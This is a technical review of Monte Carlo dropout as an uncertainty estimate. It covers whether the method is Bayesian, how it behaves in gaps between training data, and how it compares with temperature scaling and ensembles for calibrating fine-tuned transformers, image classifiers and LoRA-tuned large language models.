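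*Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero with unlimited data. It also reports that, under one assumption about label noise, the variational objective was best at a rate of 0.5, even though a network without dropout had a better log-likelihood on test data. One possible explanation in the chapter is that the dropout rate is part of the model's assumptions, so the data shouldn't be expected to determine it in this way.

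Users still often set the rate by hand. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes it as a fixed value that the user chooses. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses a rate of 12.5%, chosen because it maximised accuracy. The rate that maximises accuracy does not necessarily give the right amount of epistemic uncertainty.

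### Is the approximation Bayesian at all?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout essentially isn't Bayesian. Suppose a model has two weights, trained to 2 and 3, and a dropout rate of 0.1. Without the usual rescaling, q, the distribution that dropout samples weights from, gives a probability of 0.81 to the pair (2, 3), 0.09 each to (2, 0) and (0, 3), and 0.01 to (0, 0). The data determine only the first pair, and the other three come from setting one or both of its weights to zero. A posterior with several peaks would mean that the data have several plausible explanations, but q has several peaks whatever the data are.

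The researchers also fitted a curve made of ten overlapping bumps, a problem simple enough to have an exact posterior. Dropout could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 curves, and the true curve was not among them, so its probability under dropout was zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to dropout's distribution q was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

A probability of zero for the true curve is a weak objection by itself, because a deep ensemble of five networks also gives zero probability to all but five settings of the weights and may still predict well. A more serious problem is that the mask probabilities never depend on the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a different model, in which every weight has an on–off switch. Training finds a single best value for each weight but leaves the switches at the probabilities the user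 chose. On this reading, the spread mostly reflects an assumption made before seeing any data.

*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) is more favourable, describing training with dropout and weight decay as "performing proper variational inference at no extra cost". It cites a classifier of galaxy shapes whose calibration was much better, though not perfect, with MC dropout. This result is evidence that the method is useful, but averaging can improve calibration simply by making the probabilities less extreme, whether or not the passes are draws from a posterior.

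MC dropout could be useful even if the Bayesian argument for it fails. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) accept that a poor approximation might still produce practical uncertainty estimates. They leave open how much such methods succeed because their predictions resemble exact Bayesian ones. If the Bayesian argument can't settle whether the spread shows what the network does not know, the spread has to be tested where training data are missing.

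### What happens in a gap between training examples

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Foong and colleagues prove that the spread can't rise in a gap. Let aᵢ(x) be the input to hidden unit i, which is a linear function of the network's input x, and let wᵢ be the unit's randomly dropped output weight. If dropout doesn't affect the inputs or the biases, then

variance of the output at x = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))²

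Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other, so each term is convex, and so is their sum. Along a straight line between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the ends. So if the variance is small at two clusters of training data, it must be small everywhere between them, though it can still grow beyond them.

The researchers trained such a network, with 50 hidden units, on two clusters of points. They compared MC dropout's predictions with those from a long simulation of the exact posterior and from a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, and here it corresponds to an infinitely wide network. Both reference methods gave much less certain predictions in the gap between the clusters, while MC dropout's predictions were as confident there as at the data.

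With two or more hidden layers, dropout can in principle produce almost any pattern of means and variances, but training did not find the right one. In the gap, the dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. When the researchers started from weights that gave a wide spread in the gap, further training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is part of the problem.

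They then used ship propulsion data to test whether this matters in practice. Each method started with five labelled examples and chose 50 more, each time taking the example with the highest variance. The table compares the resulting test errors with those from random selection (lower is better).

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | MC dropout, chosen | MC dropout, random |
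|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing training points by the Gaussian process's variance cut its error by at least two thirds. Choosing them by the dropout spread tripled the error of the shallowest network and made little difference to the deeper ones. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the result shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

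Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found much the same in newer experiments. They generated points from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, added noise, and left out all data with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They used 15, 50 and 150 training points to compare it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by simulation.

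The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Noisier labels widened them equally in regions with and without data. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points and larger layers, the dropout variance was again constant, although the errors were large in the region without data.

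Combining the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starting points restored most of the widening, because the networks agreed near the data and disagreed elsewhere. A combination without dropout resembled the Bayesian methods even more closely, which suggests that the separate training rather than the dropout produced the useful signal. Combining separately trained networks, however, requires the repeated training that MC dropout is supposed to avoid.

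These are toy problems with one or two inputs, small networks and a single dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before rejecting the method. Choosing this type of Gaussian process as a benchmark also amounts to assuming that uncertainty grows far from the data, as *Deep Insights* explains. However, the Bayesian neural network's uncertainty grew there too, and the results agree with the mathematics and experiments of Foong and colleagues.

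Gal and Ghahramani's own experiment seems to contradict them. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, then made predictions far beyond the period covered by the training data. The predictions were implausible, but the dropout spread of the ReLU network was large enough to indicate this. With smoother tanh units, which level off at both ends, they had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible.

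The difference between the two kinds of units suggests that the spread depends on the size of the units' outputs, which is a simpler explanation than sensitivity to missing data. A ReLU unit's output can keep growing as the input moves away from the training data, and dropping a unit changes the prediction more when its output is large. This widens the spread at extreme inputs but not in a gap in the training data, where the outputs are no larger than usual.

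### Unfamiliar inputs in larger networks

For large networks, the evidence is more indirect. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) report that image classifiers often make highly confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data. They also cite experiments in which labelling the images with the highest MC dropout uncertainty improved a classifier significantly. These results are evidence that the passes contain useful information, but the spread can be large because an image is unfamiliar or because it is a familiar borderline case, and either kind of image may be worth labelling. Grefsrud and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs directly in synthetic classification experiments and found that MC dropout did not consistently indicate a lack of evidence.

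Loquercio and colleagues' idea about redundancy gives some reason to expect a larger spread on rare inputs, since a network may have fewer spare units for representing them. But this depends on how the network represents the input. If its early layers give a Finnish review nearly the same numbers as a vague English one, dropout in the later layers will produce nearly the same spread for both. So a large spread can be a reason to look more closely at an input, but a small one is poor evidence that the input resembles the training data.

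### Which premises fail after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning weakens the Bayesian argument further, partly because a fine-tuned model usually keeps the dropout rate from pretraining, often 0.1, whether it has 800 new examples or 80,000. Osband's objection then applies in full. Learning the rate would require training with Concrete Dropout, which is impossible if only the finished network is available. Searching for a rate on labelled data afterwards can correct the overall size of the spread, but doesn't ensure that it is largest where training data are scarce.

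The argument also assumes that training has brought the variational objective close to its minimum, but fine-tuning is short. Caiado and Hahsler, for example, fine-tuned 19 transformers for only five epochs on 800 examples. Most weights in such a model barely move from their pretrained values, so they mainly reflect the pretraining data and task. The formal posterior, by contrast, combines the fine-tuning examples with a prior centred on zero.

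Centring the prior on the pretrained weights instead would require weight decay to pull the weights towards those values. Even then, q would be a poor match, because dropout sets weights to exactly zero instead of varying them slightly around their pretrained values.

If the network was trained without dropout, the argument doesn't apply, because training never fitted q. The spread from dropout added at test time then measures how sensitive the prediction is to dropping units at random. This may still be informative, but there is no theoretical reason to call it epistemic uncertainty.

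Djupskås and colleagues advise against treating the spread as epistemic uncertainty without testing this empirically. One way to test a fine-tuned classifier is to leave a category out of the fine-tuning data, such as reviews of kitchen appliances, and see whether the spread is larger on that category than on the others. The test should also include the confidence of the deterministic pass, because if that confidence distinguishes the omitted category from the others equally well, the extra passes add nothing.

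## Does averaging improve the calibration of fine-tuned classifiers?

Averaging often improves the calibration of fine-tuned classifiers a little, but temperature scaling usually improves it far more and takes almost no extra computation. In the most detailed recent comparison, averaging followed by temperature scaling was no better on the main tasks than temperature scaling alone. How much averaging helps depends on how overconfident the network already was, which layers use dropout, and the dropout rate.

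### BERT on three text tasks

Elias Hossain and colleagues report the comparison in *UAT-LITE*, a paper named after their own method. They fine-tuned a BERT model with 110 million parameters for three epochs on each of three tasks. For SQuAD 2.0, the model here predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For MNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and for SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins.

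| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic pass | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 everywhere, T = 5 | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.101 |
| MC dropout, rates from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| "Global" MC dropout, T = 10 | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| UAT-LITE, T = 10 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
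| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-LITE, then temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The best version of MC dropout lowered the average ECE by 17% and did as well as five separately fine-tuned networks. Temperature scaling lowered it by 66%. The last two rows are the most useful to compare, because both methods use the same labelled data to fit a temperature. Of the two, UAT-LITE with ten passes had a slightly lower ECE on SQuAD and a slightly higher ECE on the other two tasks. The researchers did not fit a temperature to the average from ordinary MC dropout, which would have been the cleanest test of whether averaging adds anything.

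The three versions of MC dropout differ from each other as much as the best one differs from the deterministic pass. On MNLI, the version with a dropout rate of 0.1 worsened calibration, while the "global" version clearly improved it. Using ten passes instead of five is unlikely to explain this, since five already provide most of the gain from averaging. The dropout rates or the affected layers may have differed, but the paper gives neither for the global version.

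Hossain and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, all on the same fine-tuned network, and reported standard deviations of at most 0.002. These figures therefore reflect only the randomness of the forward passes. Repeating the fine-tuning could change the results by much more.

SNGP, another method in the comparison, had an average ECE of only 0.010. It combines a Gaussian process output layer with limits on the network's weights, and has to be part of training. The paper doesn't report SNGP's accuracy on these tasks, and a classifier that hardly separates the classes can also have an ECE close to zero.

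### Attention weighted by uncertainty

UAT-LITE is a variant of MC dropout that also changes the network's attention. In each attention layer, every word i has a score aᵢⱼ for every word j. A softmax over j turns the scores into weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the new representation of word i.

1. Run a stochastic pass with dropout rates of 0.1 for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the words at the network's input), 0.2 for the attention layers and 0.3 for the feed-forward layers.
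2. For each word, calculate the standard deviation of every entry of its embedding over the passes so far. The average over the entries is the word's uncertainty U.
3. In the next pass, multiply the attention scores by exp(−λU), with λ = 0.5. The first pass uses U = 0.
4. After T passes, average the logits and apply softmax.

By default, the multiplier depends on the uncertainty of word i, so it is the same for every word j. It therefore acts as a temperature of exp(λUᵢ) on the attention weights of word i. If Uᵢ is 0.2, the scores shrink by about 10%, which is a temperature of 1.11. This spreads the word's attention more evenly but doesn't reduce the attention other words give to unstable words, although the paper says it does.

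A variant that uses Uⱼ can reduce attention to an unstable word, but only if the word's score is positive, because shrinking a negative score toward zero raises it. This variant had the lowest ECE on SST-2 and MNLI of the alternatives the researchers tried, but it sharply reduced accuracy on SQuAD.

I also doubt that U measures the network's uncertainty about a word. Dropout at rate p gives an embedding entry e a standard deviation of |e|√(p/(1−p)), which is |e|/3 when p = 0.1. So, apart from sampling noise, U is a third of the entries' average absolute value. BERT normally rescales the embeddings to similar sizes just before applying dropout, so U should be nearly the same for every word.

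Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between U and the length of the embedding, which they take as evidence that U isn't just a measure of size, but sampling noise would also explain the lack of correlation. When they multiplied all embeddings by a constant, which should leave the ranking of words by U unchanged, the rank correlation with the original ranking was only 0.10 to 0.23, so most of the differences in U may have been noise.

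Compared with MC dropout at the same rates, UAT-LITE reduced the average ECE from 0.116 to 0.096, although it did worse on SST-2. But global MC dropout, which doesn't change attention, had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all three tasks. Averaging logits may be part of the reason, because it removes most of the softening that averaging probabilities produces.

The abstract gives an average relative reduction in ECE of about 20% compared with the deterministic pass, but in the main results average ECE fell by 10%, from 0.107 to 0.096. ECE fell by 12% on SQuAD and 22% on MNLI, and rose by 15% on SST-2.

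Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with these. For UAT-LITE on SQuAD, the ECE is 0.165 in the main comparison, 0.062 in a comparison of different encoders, and about 0.33 in a test of how to define U. In a smaller experiment with 500 SST-2 sentences, UAT-LITE improved ECE from 0.062 to 0.055 instead of worsening it. Randomly swapping 5% of the characters in that experiment raised the ECE to about 0.13 with either method. The secondary experiments mostly used one seed, and such large differences suggest that they used different networks or settings from the main comparison.

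### How many passes, and how long they take

Hossain and colleagues tested three, five and ten passes with three values of λ. Averaged over those values, the ECE was 0.069 with three passes and 0.066 with either five or ten. They conclude that the gains diminish beyond five passes.

This agrees with the general argument that most of the benefit comes from the first few passes, but the experiment is too small to show where the gains stop. With λ = 0.1, going from five passes to ten improved ECE slightly more than going from three to five, but with λ = 0.5, going from five to ten made ECE worse. These changes were all below 0.005 and came from a single seed. In another experiment, UAT-LITE's ECE on MNLI had a standard deviation of 0.003 between seeds.

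The paper labels the experiment SQuAD, but the accuracy of about 71% and the ECE of 0.064 to 0.070 match its MNLI results much better, so the plateau may apply to MNLI instead.

Ten passes of UAT-LITE took 1,427 milliseconds for a batch of 32 inputs on an Nvidia A100 processor, 22.7 times as long as the 63 milliseconds for a deterministic pass. Temperature scaling added less than one millisecond.

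The 22.7-fold figure is specific to UAT-LITE. Ten ordinary passes in sequence should take about ten times as long as one, so each UAT-LITE pass took more than twice as long as a normal pass, probably because of the modified attention and the calculation of U. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the same BERT model took 39 milliseconds with UAT-LITE and 7 without it, a 5.6-fold increase, which would fit five passes and a more efficient set-up. The researchers suggest using the method offline or only for doubtful inputs.

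### Results on shifted data

A temperature fitted on one kind of text may be wrong for another, so shifted data could favour averaging. Hossain and colleagues first tested the MNLI classifier on the "mismatched" part of MNLI, whose texts come from different genres than the training data. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, at 0.021, compared with 0.033 for global MC dropout, 0.040 for UAT-LITE and 0.056 for the deterministic pass. This is a weak test of robustness, because the classifier was more accurate (75% against 72%) and better calibrated on the mismatched texts than on the matched ones.

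They then used four datasets that differ more from the training data. HANS and ANLI contain sentence pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. SNLI has sentence pairs based on image captions, and IMDb has film reviews.

| Test set | Accuracy | Deterministic | MC dropout | UAT-LITE | Temperature scaling | UAT-LITE and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
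| HANS | 48% | 0.309 | 0.251 | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.191 |
| ANLI | 31% | 0.421 | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.344 |
| SNLI | 68% | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| IMDb | 83% | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

The accuracy column is for the deterministic pass. MC dropout improved calibration on all four sets, most clearly on SNLI, but temperature scaling improved it more on every set. HANS was the only set where combining UAT-LITE with temperature scaling gave better calibration than temperature scaling alone.

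On HANS and ANLI, the classifier was about as accurate as guessing, so almost any method that lowers confidence reduces ECE, whether or not it recognises difficult inputs. UAT-LITE did improve accuracy on the HANS pairs in which one sentence doesn't follow from the other. For one type of these pairs, accuracy rose from 34% to 56%. But overall accuracy on HANS stayed at 48%, so the classifier must have made correspondingly more mistakes on the other pairs.

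Results on two sets of medical questions were mixed, and each comes from a single seed. On PubMedQA, UAT-LITE lowered the ECE from 0.114 to 0.103, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.128. This is the clearest case in the paper where averaging did better than a fitted temperature. On MedQA, UAT-LITE raised the ECE from 0.033 to 0.040, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.023. Accuracy on MedQA was only about 25% with either method.

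### Accepting only confident predictions

In selective prediction, a system accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and leaves the rest to a human. With a threshold of 0.9, Hossain and colleagues obtained these results.

| Method | MNLI, accepted | MNLI, accuracy of accepted | SQuAD, accepted | SQuAD, accuracy of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic pass | 39% | 88% | 47% | 70% |
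| MC dropout, T = 10 | 30% | 90% | 39% | 70% |
| UAT-LITE, T = 10 | 32% | 89% | 41% | 70% |
| Temperature scaling | 18% | 94% | 0% | – |

The researchers present the low acceptance rate under temperature scaling as a side effect of compressing confidence. On SQuAD, however, accepting nothing was reasonable, because the predictions that the deterministic network made with more than 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time. MC dropout and UAT-LITE accepted fewer predictions than the deterministic pass, but those they accepted were no more accurate.

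Results at a fixed threshold depend on both the predictions' confidence levels and their ranking by confidence. The area under the risk–coverage curve depends only on the ranking. It is the average error rate among accepted predictions as the share accepted grows from the most confident prediction to all of them, so lower is better.

By this measure, averaging made little difference. On MNLI, the score was 0.145 for the deterministic pass and 0.148 for both MC dropout and UAT-LITE. On SQuAD, MC dropout improved the score from 0.319 to 0.315. On the shifted sets, MC dropout was slightly better on SNLI and slightly worse on the other three. The largest change was on IMDb, where the score worsened from 0.064 to 0.070. The paper therefore provides little support for its claim that UAT-LITE makes selective prediction more reliable.

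### Dropout in the last layers only

Kamsteeg and colleagues tested a version of MC dropout that needs much less computation. They applied dropout only to the fully connected layer they had added on top of RoBERTa, so RoBERTa itself could run just once for each pair of records. They averaged ten passes and tried a grid of dropout rates between 0.05 and 0.95, choosing the rate that gave the lowest ECE on validation data without reducing the F1 score, a measure of how well the classifier finds matching pairs. They also chose the temperature by its ECE on validation data. All results are averages over five fine-tuning runs.

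| Dataset | Test pairs | Deterministic ECE | MC dropout ECE | Temperature scaling ECE | Average dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy (products) | 1,916 | 0.0193 | 0.0193 | 0.0147 | 0.39 |
| DBLP-ACM (citations) | 2,473 | 0.0041 | 0.0038 | 0.0036 | 0.58 |
| DBLP-ACM with misplaced fields | 2,473 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 | 0.0038 | 0.56 |
| iTunes-Amazon (songs) | 109 | 0.0391 | 0.0381 | 0.0352 | 0.85 |
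| iTunes-Amazon with misplaced fields | 109 | 0.0410 | 0.0381 | 0.0377 | 0.91 |
| Company | 22,503 | 0.0552 | 0.0543 | 0.0424 | 0.50 |

MC dropout almost never changed calibration by a statistically significant amount. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on every dataset, by between 8% and 24%, and four of the six reductions were significant. But on Abt-Buy, it increased the root-mean-square calibration error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

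Kamsteeg and colleagues suggest that the passes were too correlated, because the added layer received the same input from RoBERTa each time. The very high dropout rates support this. If removing 91% of the units doesn't reduce the F1 score, the units must be largely redundant and the passes nearly identical.

A rough calculation shows how small the effect of averaging can be. Suppose 768 units, the width of RoBERTa's base version, contribute equally to a logit of 6, which is a confidence of 0.998. Even at a dropout rate of 0.9, the logit's standard deviation is only 0.65, and averaging many passes lowers the confidence to 0.997. Dividing the logit by 2.24, the average temperature the researchers found for Abt-Buy, lowers the confidence to 0.94. Dropout would have a larger effect if some contributions cancelled out.

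### Five encoders, inside and outside their training domain

An older study covers more models and is more favourable to averaging. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with six random seeds each. The tasks were sentiment analysis, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a description. They tested each classifier on data like its training data and on a different domain, such as restaurant reviews for a classifier trained on film reviews. The test sets had about 4,900 to 19,000 examples.

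MC dropout, with ten passes at each model's default dropout rate, generally reduced ECE more than an ensemble of five networks did, but less than temperature scaling. All three methods helped more outside the training domain, where the deterministic classifiers were less well calibrated. Temperature scaling remained the most effective there, even though its temperatures came from validation data in the original domain.

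The exception was choosing continuations outside the training domain, where MC dropout made fewer mistakes but usually became overconfident, which increased the ECE. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to sharper predicted probabilities. Averaging over noise centred on the deterministic logits would have softened the probabilities, so dropout must have shifted the average logits as well as adding noise.

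The weak result for ensembles also differs from experiments on image networks trained from scratch, where deep ensembles were clearly better calibrated than MC dropout. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too correlated. In some later comparisons, the ensemble members have even more in common, to save computation. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), for example, the ensemble for SST-2 was three small classifiers on one fine-tuned BERT, and MC dropout came close to its accuracy. Such an ensemble is much easier to match than a full deep ensemble.

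An ensemble can be useful even when its members share a starting point. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) create all members from one pretrained network. They split each weight matrix into fixed directions and adjustable strengths, then train a separate set of strengths, biases and a small output layer for each member. They report that this improves calibration and performs about as well as an ordinary ensemble, with less than 1% more parameters. Training the members to differ may therefore work better than randomly dropping units from a finished network, but it requires training.

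### Image classifiers on pretrained features

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, measured how much miscalibration remained in image classifiers after averaging. They froze two pretrained networks, BiT and CoAtNet, and trained a new classifier with dropout on the networks' features. This adapts less of the model than fine-tuning the whole network does. They used CIFAR-100 twice, once with its 100 classes and once with those classes merged into 20 broader groups.

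The researchers then applied isotonic regression to the averaged predictions. This method uses labelled data to fit a non-decreasing step function that maps each predicted probability to a calibrated one. They trained and tested each combination 30 times.

| Dataset | Pretrained network | Accuracy | ECE after averaging | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BiT | 91% | 0.066 | 0.005 |
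| CIFAR-10 | CoAtNet | 93% | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | BiT | 79% | 0.097 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | CoAtNet | 80% | 0.232 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | BiT | 68% | 0.160 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | CoAtNet | 72% | 0.138 | 0.028 |

The averaged predictions were far from calibrated in most cases, and a correction fitted on labelled data removed most of the error. The study did not include a deterministic pass for comparison, so its results don't show whether averaging improved calibration, worsened it or had no effect.

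CoAtNet was underconfident for many of its predictions on the 20 groups, where its accuracy was 80% and its ECE was 0.232. If every bin were overconfident, the ECE would equal the average confidence minus the accuracy, which can't exceed 0.20 because confidence can't exceed 1.

Another result also suggests that this classifier was underconfident. Gharoun and colleagues divided the entropy of each averaged prediction by its highest possible value and called a prediction certain if the result was below 0.2. With 20 classes, this requires a confidence of roughly 90% if the remaining probability is spread evenly. Only 6.7% of predictions were certain by this definition, although 80% of all predictions were correct. Fewer than 1% of the certain predictions were wrong. Softening the predictions further would have made calibration worse. Fitting a temperature could have sharpened them instead, if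 the search allowed values below 1.

### Why the results differ

The amount of overconfidence before averaging explains part of the disagreement. Hossain and colleagues applied UAT-LITE to BERT models of five sizes and to five encoders pretrained on general, medical or scientific text, with one seed each. UAT-LITE lowered ECE by 0.001 to 0.014 in the five cases where the deterministic ECE was below 0.10, and by 0.048 to 0.075 in four cases where it was between 0.12 and 0.14. A small ECE leaves less room for improvement, which also helps to explain the small changes in the record-matching classifiers.

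The largest BERT model is an exception. It had the highest deterministic ECE, 0.152, and UAT-LITE raised that to 0.172. The researchers suggest that noise may disrupt attention patterns that were already stable in such a large model.

A classifier's calibration before averaging also depends on when training stops. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Torch-Uncertainty* that the version of a network that scores best on one validation metric may do poorly on another. Kamsteeg and colleagues trained for 40 epochs and kept the version with the highest F1 score. Choosing a version partly by its calibration might reduce overconfidence without any extra passes at test time.

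The dropout rate matters because noise affects accuracy as well as confidence. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, averaging reduces the ECE only if it lowers average confidence more than it lowers accuracy. Assuming BERT was overconfident in every bin on MNLI, global MC dropout lowered its average confidence from about 80% to 77%, while its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 70.9%. This closed about a quarter of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A higher rate would lower confidence further, but fine-tuned transformers can lose a lot of accuracy at high rates. This may be why MC dropout with rates of up to 0.3 had a higher average ECE than the deterministic pass.

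Where dropout is applied can matter more than its rate. Dropout throughout the transformer changes the representation that reaches the output layer, so even a rate of 0.1 can have a visible effect. In the record-matching experiments, dropout was applied only after RoBERTa, and even rates above 0.8 changed little. Those experiments are good evidence against this version of MC dropout, which takes less compute, but they don't show what dropout inside RoBERTa would have done.

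Small test sets make some of the differences impossible to interpret. The iTunes-Amazon test sets have 109 pairs each, and the deterministic classifier made about five mistakes on the version without misplaced fields. Its accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, much more than the 0.001 by which MC dropout changed the ECE.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE well above zero on only 109 pairs. If nine of them fell into nearly empty bins with an average gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy, they would account for 0.033 of the 0.039 ECE. Repeating the fine-tuning five times doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same pairs.

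## Does it work for fine-tuned large language models?

Averaging dropout passes makes fine-tuned large language models (LLMs) somewhat better calibrated but leaves them clearly overconfident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested four such models on five tasks in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* and found that averaging lowered the mean expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.160 to 0.138. Newer methods replace dropout with other kinds of noise, but most only estimate uncertainty and leave the predicted probabilities unchanged.

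### Where dropout can act

An LLM predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. To use it as a classifier, one can ask it a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". MC dropout averages these probabilities over the passes, as it would for any classifier. But many LLMs have no dropout, unlike BERT and its relatives, which have it throughout the network.

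Doyle (2025), in *BayesLoRA*, explains that LLMs don't need dropout because they are so large and train on so much data. The paper gives no evidence that most LLMs omit it, but open models are easy to check. The configuration files of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss set attention dropout to zero. However, these files describe how a model runs, not how its developers pretrained it, and other models need to be checked separately.

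Fine-tuning with LoRA often brings some dropout back. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, beside it. Apart from a constant factor, the output for an input x is

Wx + BAx

A reduces the d numbers in x to r numbers, and B expands them again. If W is square, with d = 4,096 and r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of W's 16.8 million. Dropout in this added part, called the adapter, disturbs BAx but not Wx. The disturbed output becomes the input to the next layer, so the noise still spreads through the rest of the model.

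Limiting the noise to a small adapter saves little computation, because adapters usually sit in every layer and each pass has to run almost the whole model again. If the model uses the averaged probabilities to choose each token of a long answer, it needs T passes for every token. Noisy passes over a finished answer take much less time, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once.

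### Small gains in calibration

Wang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on five tasks. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge consist of science questions. In the two versions of WinoGrande, the model has to identify which of two things a sentence refers to, and in BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For MC dropout, they used a dropout rate of 0.02 and four passes. The table gives averages over the five tasks, each based on three runs.

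| Model | Accuracy, deterministic | Accuracy, MC dropout | ECE, deterministic | ECE, MC dropout | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.838 | 0.834 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.114 | 0.101 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.180 | 0.156 | 0.167 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.129 | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.122 |

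MC dropout had a lower ECE than the deterministic pass in all 20 combinations of model and task, by 5% to 25%. Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers don't report how much ECE varied between seeds, so we can't compare each gain with that variation. But a lower ECE in all 20 cases would be very unlikely if MC dropout had no effect.

It is less clear that averaging caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues set the dropout rate to 0.02 during fine-tuning, so the MC dropout models may have been trained differently from the deterministic ones. A deterministic pass through the dropout-trained models would have separated the effect of averaging from the effect of training.

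A rough calculation suggests that training played a part. If Llama 3 was overconfident in every bin on OpenBookQA, its average confidence was 96.0% in the deterministic pass and 92.7% with MC dropout. To lower confidence that much through averaging alone, a two-class logit of 3.2 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2. That seems like a lot of noise for a method that drops 2% of the inputs to small added matrices.

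Temperature scaling did worse than MC dropout in 13 of the 20 cases, unlike in most experiments with smaller models. However, its results look too poor for this to be a fair comparison. For Mistral on BoolQ, it lowered the ECE only from 0.102 to 0.100. The accuracy was 0.896, so the average confidence must still have been close to 1, and a higher temperature would have lowered it. For Qwen, the reported accuracy with temperature scaling differs from that of the deterministic pass on four tasks, although dividing the logits by τ can't change the predicted label. Those results must come from different networks or contain errors.

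MC dropout also improved calibration on questions from outside the fine-tuning dataset. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on OpenBookQA and tested it on two other sets of science questions and four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.184 for the deterministic pass, 0.155 for MC dropout and 0.163 for temperature scaling.

The difference was much larger after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, where the model writes its answers in words. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the average ECE was 0.198 for the deterministic pass, 0.153 for MC dropout and 0.300 for temperature scaling. The researchers had fitted the temperature τ to the geometric mean of the token probabilities in written answers, which is a different kind of confidence from the probability of a single answer letter. The result is a good reason not to reuse a temperature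 on another kind of task, but it is weak evidence that averaging is better than a temperature fitted to the right task.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied why fine-tuned LLMs become overconfident. They sorted the training questions by whether the model could already answer them. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 only on questions it could answer, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but confidence kept growing. With questions it couldn't answer, accuracy and confidence rose together. Adding label smoothing only for the questions the model could already answer reduced Llama 3's average ECE on the five tasks to 0.045. This improved calibration much more than MC dropout did, but it requires changing the training.

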